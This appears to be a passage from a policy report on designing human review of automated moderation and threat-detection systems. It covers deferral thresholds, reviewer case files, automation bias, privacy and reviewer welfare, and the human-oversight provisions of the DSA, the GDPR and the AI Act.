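A review process has to get the missing fact to a person and then, as the Kenwood alert showed, make sure that person's decision stands. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reviewers need four things: a way to intervene, the information to judge the case, the authority to override the system, and intentions that fit the job. The EDPS takes these conditions from earlier research.

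If human review fails to meet one condition, meeting the others can be useless. Between 2014 and 2019, advisers at Polish job centres could formally override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, but they had too much work and too little guidance, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff had the power to stop mistaken debt notices to welfare recipients, but their targets rewarded the number of notices they issued.

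### Actions the system may never take alone

An organisation should sort its possible actions by how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could reverse it. It should do this before setting thresholds, because the same score can lead to a warning label or a police referral. A platform that removes a joke and restores it an hour later has done little damage, but nobody can undo the Tennessee girl's night in a cell. Police referrals, involuntary hospitalisation and permanent bans should therefore always wait for a person. So should permanent deletion, which is easy to avoid by hiding material instead. If the software in Lawrence had hidden the students' photographs, officials could have looked at them.

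Small penalties can add up to a serious one. The Oversight Board warns that automation moves so quickly that violations can accumulate until an account is disabled. Requiring a person to approve the ban won't help much unless that person looks again at the posts behind the violations instead of only counting them.

The Board considers labels less intrusive than removal, but milder actions have drawbacks too. Meta restored a video of hostages taken from Israel on 7 October 2023, but put it behind a warning screen, hid it from under-18s and excluded it from recommendations. The Board questioned whether such limits are justified for posts that draw attention to human rights abuses. It considers a label too weak for sexual deepfakes, because the harm comes from people sharing and seeing the image.

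Permitting any automatic action once the score is high enough is risky, because a score may not mean what it appears to. Omnilert's software reportedly identified Taki Allen's crisp packet as a gun with 90% confidence, although hardly any of the alerts that reached the county's schools needed the police.

### When to defer a case

For reversible actions, such as removing a post, the organisation can compare expected losses. In an invented example, a system is 80% sure that a post breaks the rules. A wrongful removal counts as a loss of 10 and a review as a loss of 1. For simplicity, any mistake by a reviewer also counts as a loss of 10, whether they remove a harmless post or leave up a harmful one.

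| Option | Cost of review | Expected cost of mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the post automatically | 0 | 20% × 10 = 2 | 2 |
| Ask a reviewer who has the conversation and errs 5% of the time | 1 | 5% × 10 = 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Ask a reviewer who sees only what the machine saw and errs 20% of the time | 1 | 20% × 10 = 2 | 3 |

The reviewer who doesn't see the conversation makes as many mistakes as the machine, so the organisation pays for the review and gains nothing. At these prices, review is worthwhile only if the reviewer is wrong less than 10% of the time.

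More generally, write p for the probability that the post breaks the rules, e for the reviewer's error rate, r for the cost of a review and C for the cost of a mistake. The system should defer a post that it would otherwise remove when

$$p < 1-e-\frac{r}{C}$$

The cut-off is 85% (1 − 0.05 − 0.1) when reviewers see the conversation and 70% when they don't. Giving reviewers context therefore improves each decision and makes it worth sending them more cases.

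The result depends heavily on whose losses the company counts. The company pays for the review, but most of the harm from a wrongful removal falls on the user. If the company counts only its own losses and sets the cost of a mistake at 2 instead of 10, automatic removal costs 0.4 and even the well-informed reviewer costs 1.1. By its own figures, the company would be right never to defer this post, though legal duties can change that calculation.

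Researchers have studied such rules for decades. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), Chow showed that a classifier that has the true probabilities should decline to decide whenever its confidence falls below a level that depends on how much worse a mistake is than declining. Later work on learning to defer also accounts for how often the person errs on each kind of case. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023), a system learned when to rely on a model's reading of a mammogram and when to rely on clinicians. Compared with the usual practice of having two people read each scan, it reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%.

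That test used past scans, so no clinician was working with the system. Mammogram readings are also easier to check than moderation decisions, because later medical tests can show who had cancer, while a moderation decision can often be checked only against another person's reading of the same post.

A rule based only on confidence can also fail because a system may be confident only because it lacks a fact that would lower its confidence. It might score a message at 99% and never defer it, when one earlier line would show that it was a joke. EDPS likewise warns against assuming that systems will hand over unusual cases, since many have no mechanism for doing so. The organisation should also defer cases with recognisable gaps, such as a reply without its thread, a quotation without its source, or text in a language for which nobody has measured the system's accuracy. Meta's rule for breast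 cancer images similarly sends pictures with signs of a medical purpose to a person, regardless of the nudity detector's confidence.

*Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), from the American digital rights group EFF, cites research that found that datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili contain inconsistent and inaccurate labels, partly because companies hire few annotators who speak these languages. A confidence score of 80% in such a language may be little more than a guess, so the formula shouldn't use it.

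### How much work review creates

Real threats are rare in the invented base-rate example, so reviewers have to find 95 of them among 10,094 flags. At five minutes per flag, this takes about 841 hours. If the million messages arrive every day, the organisation needs at least 105 people working eight-hour shifts without a break.

If these reviewers keep 90% of the real threats and only 1% of the false alarms, about 86 threats and 100 false alarms remain, and precision rises from 0.9% to about 46%. More than half the remaining flags are still for harmless people, so automatic police referral at this stage would be a mistake. The reviewers have also dismissed nine or ten real threats. Including the five that the software never flagged, about 14 or 15 of the original 100 have been missed.

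Precision depends far more on the 1% than on the 90%. If reviewers couldn't see the conversation and kept 20% of the false alarms, they would pass on about 2,000 harmless messages along with the same 86 threats, for a precision of only 4%.

Giving the software context before human review would save reviewers much of the work. If the software could then clear nine in ten false alarms without dismissing a real threat, about 1,095 flags would remain, and reviewing them would take 91 hours. These cases would probably be harder, so the organisation could use some of the saved time to review them for longer.

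### Looking for misses

Review of flagged messages can't recover the five threats that the software left among 989,906 unflagged ones. Reading a random sample of the unflagged messages is unlikely to find them either, because a sample of 10,000 would contain 0.05 threats on average. Reviewers would have to read about 198,000 messages to expect to find one threat, which would take about 16,500 hours at five minutes a message.

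Targeted sampling instead focuses on places where misses are more likely. Reviewers could check messages that scored just below the threshold, messages that two detectors scored very differently, or conversations in which somebody later expressed fear. Suppose three of the five threats are among the 10,000 unflagged messages with the highest scores. Reading those messages would find three threats, compared with an average of 0.05 from reading 10,000 unflagged messages chosen at random.

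With this approach, reviewers find only the kinds of threat they thought to look for. A user who plans an attack in calm, ordinary language may not appear in any of these groups, so the organisation should still review a small random sample.

The system also needs to record each message's chance of selection. If reviewers check one in 100 messages from a group and find two threats, their best estimate for the group is 200, with a wide margin of error. Counting only the two would understate how many threats the system missed. Yue and Vance's Threadsafe also selects messages for people to check, but it does so to correct a trend in toxicity. None of the studies described here tested targeted sampling as a way to find rare threats.

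### The reviewer's case file

A case file gives the reviewer the facts that could change what the message means. For the invented message "Tomorrow I'm going to kill every one of them", it might look like this:

| Part of the file | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Surrounding conversation | The messages before and after, in order, including the friend's question about losing to the same four players |
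| Language and local knowledge | Whether players of that game use "kill" this way, with a note from someone who knows the slang |
| History | Earlier messages about the four people, friendly as well as hostile, and the outcome of any earlier flags |
| Purpose | Signs that the text is chat, homework, fiction or a quotation |
| Unknowns | Whether the four are players or classmates, and whether the export includes every participant's messages |

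The file should include a continuous stretch of the conversation rather than a set of search results. It should also show where each claim comes from. If the original claim is "His neighbour thinks he owns a gun", every summary must still attribute it to the neighbour.

The list of unknowns is easy to leave out because nothing in the record prompts anyone to write it. A fixed set of questions would help, such as who the listener is, what came before, and which facts would make the message innocent. A language model could draft the list, but a person should check it because the models missed so many omissions in clinical notes. Any question that stays unanswered should be noted in the file.

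A machine's explanation of its score cannot replace this evidence. EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with help from a model. The clinicians chose significantly less accurately when the model's recommendation was wrong and came with a simple, easily understood explanation. A highlighted phrase such as "kill every one of them" could mislead a moderator in the same way, because it clearly explains the flag but gives no information about the game.

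The labelling experiments show that reading a thread changes people's judgements, which is good evidence for including the conversation. The complete file, with its history and list of unknowns, is still a proposal.

### Judging the case before seeing the score

A reviewer who sees "90% likely to be a threat" may read the conversation with that number in mind. EDPS describes a study in which 27 radiologists, even experienced ones, read mammograms significantly less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong. One remedy is to have reviewers record a judgement and a reason before they see the machine's recommendation. If the two disagree, the reviewer can look again or send the case to a colleague.

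In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestions for healthier meal ingredients. One design had participants make their own choice before they saw the suggestion. As a group, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so busy reviewers may try to bypass such a step.

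All of Horowitz and Kahn's participants also answered before they received advice, so the experiment can't show whether this helped. Neither study involved threats or moderation.

Even with the score hidden, reviewers who see only flagged messages know that the system rated each one as suspicious. Mixing in some ordinary messages would weaken that clue. Adding old cases with known answers would let the organisation measure its reviewers' error rates and so check the 5% in the deferral rule, which is otherwise unverified.

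### Outcomes between dismissal and a police call

Reviewers who can only choose between "harmless" and "threat" will guess when the file doesn't contain enough information to decide. They need a third option, "more information needed", that lets them ask for a specific fact. A moderator could request the rest of a thread, consult someone who speaks the language, or ask the user what a post was for. Each request should name the missing fact and set a deadline, so that reviewers don't use this option to put off difficult cases.

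Meta's appeals form shows that most people who appeal will supply context when asked, though the Board's figures don't show how often their explanations were true or changed the decision. Asking is the wrong approach for some threats, because it could warn a dangerous person or put the person who reported them at risk.

When concern remains, the organisation can often take a step short of a police referral. A platform can temporarily hide a post, a school can ask a counsellor or parent to talk to the student, and a chatbot can try to calm the conversation and suggest help. In her letter, O'Leary promises that ChatGPT will direct distressed users to helplines in their country or region when their location is known. She gives no evidence of how many users follow such suggestions.

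Schools have tested a more thorough version. In *A Randomized Controlled Study of the Virginia Student Threat Assessment Guidelines* (2012), Cornell, Allen and Fan randomly assigned 40 schools either to start using the guidelines or to wait. Under the guidelines, a school team finds out what a student meant and how serious the threat is before choosing a response. At schools using them, students who made threats were more likely to receive counselling and a meeting with their parents, and less likely to receive a long suspension or a transfer to another school. Attacks are too rare for a study of this size to show whether the guidelines prevented any. The study does show that schools can respond to threats with less punishment, which might have helped the Tennessee girl.

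### Making a cancellation hold

The organisation has to decide who can dismiss an alert and what happens to everyone else's copy. Keeping one live record for each alert would be safer than sending a separate text message, as Kenwood did. When an authorised person cancels the alert, the picture and video on every phone change to show that it is closed. The police dispatcher sees the same status, and anybody reopening the case has to give a new reason. Sending the original alert to fewer people would also reduce the number who can act on it by mistake.

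This proposal is based on one incident, but engineers could test most of it in an afternoon by cancelling a practice alert while somebody watches the video.

Serious actions may need two reviewers who judge each case separately. If each wrongly confirms 5% of harmless cases and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in only 0.25% of them. But if both see the same isolated sentence, they will probably make the same mistakes, and the figure could be close to 5%. A second reviewer helps most when they know something the first doesn't, such as the slang of a game or the habits of a particular student.

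Once a reviewer finds an error, someone has to correct its source as well as the individual case. For the Colombian cartoon, the source was an entry in the matching bank. An organisation could automatically suspend any entry once, for example, eight of the first ten appeals against it succeed. It should also remove any penalties the mistake caused and notify everyone who received the accusation, including the police.

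Reviewers should also record whether the system lacked the relevant fact or had it but didn't use it, so that engineers can choose the right fix. Training on every human decision without this information would be risky, because a reviewer who hadn't seen the conversation may have confirmed the system's mistake.

### What EU law requires

European law requires human review at several stages. The Digital Services Act, in the final text from the Council of the European Union, covers appeals. Under Article 20(6), online platforms must have appropriately qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints, and can't make these decisions solely by automated means. People can complain when a platform removes their post or leaves up a post they reported, so the duty also covers posts the platform may have wrongly left up. Very small companies are generally exempt.

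A platform can still make the first decision to remove a post automatically, but Article 20(6) would rule out a purely automatic rejection of an appeal, like the one in the Al-Shifa case, if the user were in the EU. The article doesn't specify how long staff must spend or what they must see, and a company might argue that staff can supervise the system without reading each complaint. Article 20(4) requires the platform to reverse its decision when a complaint contains sufficient grounds, so users have a reason to supply missing context.

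The Act comes closer to requiring a case file when a platform considers suspending someone who frequently posts plainly illegal material. Under Article 23(3), the platform must assess each case individually and consider all relevant facts in the information available to it, including the user's intention where it can identify this, but it doesn't have to look for more facts.

Article 18 encourages faster action. A hosting service that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life must promptly inform the authorities and provide all the relevant information it has. The duty to provide all relevant information is helpful, because the police should receive the conversation along with the alarming line. But the article requires only a suspicion, which could be a lower standard than the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI once looked for. The shooting in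 Tumbler Ridge happened in Canada, where the Act does not apply.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, people have at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The right to express a point of view is useful when the system lacks context, because the person affected may be the only one who knows the missing fact.

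Losing one post may not be significant enough for Article 22 to apply, though losing an account on which someone's income depends plausibly is. The article also doesn't cover systems that only advise a person who then decides. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, likewise describes automated processing as processing without human intervention. A company could exploit this by having an employee approve every recommendation. The EDPS argues that if people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, but its paper says it offers no legal interpretation.

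The European Commission's November 2025 proposal, tracked in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, originally included changes to Article 22. *The Digital Omnibus*, from the European digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the plan to weaken the article, though the draft could still change.

The AI Act is the most specific about human oversight, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires these systems to let people understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, override them and stop them. For certain biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for the police and border authorities if they consider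 it disproportionate, which removes the protection in some of the cases where a false match does the most harm.

Article 14 mainly concerns the reviewer's understanding of the machine. It doesn't expressly require the reviewer to have facts the machine lacked. A moderator could understand a classifier perfectly, have a working stop button, and still not know that a threat was about a game.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. According to the National Law Review, the areas with the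 2027 date include education and law enforcement. The Annex lists particular uses within each area, so a system used in a school isn't automatically high-risk. Ordinary content moderation isn't on the list.

The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the operator is a public or a private body (*Recital 24*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 14 would therefore probably not require human review of a European programme like SKYNET. However, the boundary of the exclusion is uncertain. An article on Verfassungsblog, a legal scholarship site, points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, and that other laws may still restrict what the exclusion allows.

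### Cost, delay, privacy and harm to reviewers

Reviewing every automated decision would be very expensive. TikTok's automated systems removed about 105 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, and checking them all at five minutes each would take 8.75 million hours. If 97.6% of the removals were correct, reviewers would spend about three and a half hours for each mistake they found, assuming they caught every one. This is a strong reason to defer only selected cases to reviewers and check samples of the rest. Police referrals are few and do far more harm when they are wrong, so the expense of reviewing everything is not a good reason to leave them unreviewed.

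Delay is a better objection to human review when someone may be about to attack. Review can be quick, as when officials at Kenwood examined a video and cancelled the alert in about two minutes, but only if the reviewer already has the evidence. Requests for more information should have a time limit that depends on the danger. If a message names a school and says "in ten minutes", the reviewer should call the police and tell them what is still unknown. Delay can also harm innocent speakers, because a video of an air strike loses much of its value as news if a platform holds it for three days.

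Human review makes privacy harder to protect because the context reviewers need is often other private messages. In the base-rate example, reviewers open about 105 harmless people's conversations for every real threat the software flagged, and those conversations include messages from friends who did nothing to attract attention. An organisation can limit the intrusion by showing reviewers the nearest messages first and requiring a reason to open more. It can also log each access and delete the file after a set period. Under the GDPR, decisions that rely on the exceptions in Article 22 generally can't use health data and other sensitive information, so a system can't simply take in everybody's medical history to improve its threat scores.

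The work also harms the people who do it. EDPS describes outsourced moderators who have seconds to judge graphic violence or child abuse material, often without mental health support. It argues that effective review depends on stable contracts, fair wages and healthy hours. Longer files could make the exposure worse, since understanding one disturbing message may mean reading 50 others. Sending only the hardest cases to people also removes the dull, harmless ones that give them a rest. Employers can blur images until the reviewer needs them, limit shifts and rotate staff, but these measures reduce the number of cases each person can review. Each review therefore costs more than five minutes' pay, and the deferral rule should account for that.

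### Monitoring that should not happen

These objections may mean that a particular system shouldn't exist. EDPS says that human oversight should complement a reliable system, not compensate for a defective one. Similarly, under the Santa Clara Principles, a set of moderation standards that EFF endorses, companies should use automated identification and removal only when they have sufficiently high confidence in its quality and accuracy, whether or not people review the results.

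Ben Green proposes that, before using an automated system, an agency justify it with evidence, including evidence that the planned oversight works, and then submit it for democratic approval. A public debate could also consider harms that a count of alerts would miss, such as a depressed student no longer writing to a friend because the school might read the messages.

Supporters of monitoring argue that declining to monitor also harms people. If even a few of the imminent threats that Lawrence officials say their software caught were real, switching it off could lead to deaths. The cost rule can't settle this, because false alarms and missed threats harm different people. Parents who fear a suicide may accept false alarms that mainly affect other people's children.

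The case for monitoring is strongest when the organisation can lawfully get the missing context and respond in a way that does little harm if it is wrong. A school counsellor who already knows the student can often do both. The case is weakest when an agency scores millions of strangers, can't ask them anything, and has few responses milder than surveillance or arrest. A reviewer added to that system could approve flags but would lack the facts needed to reject them.
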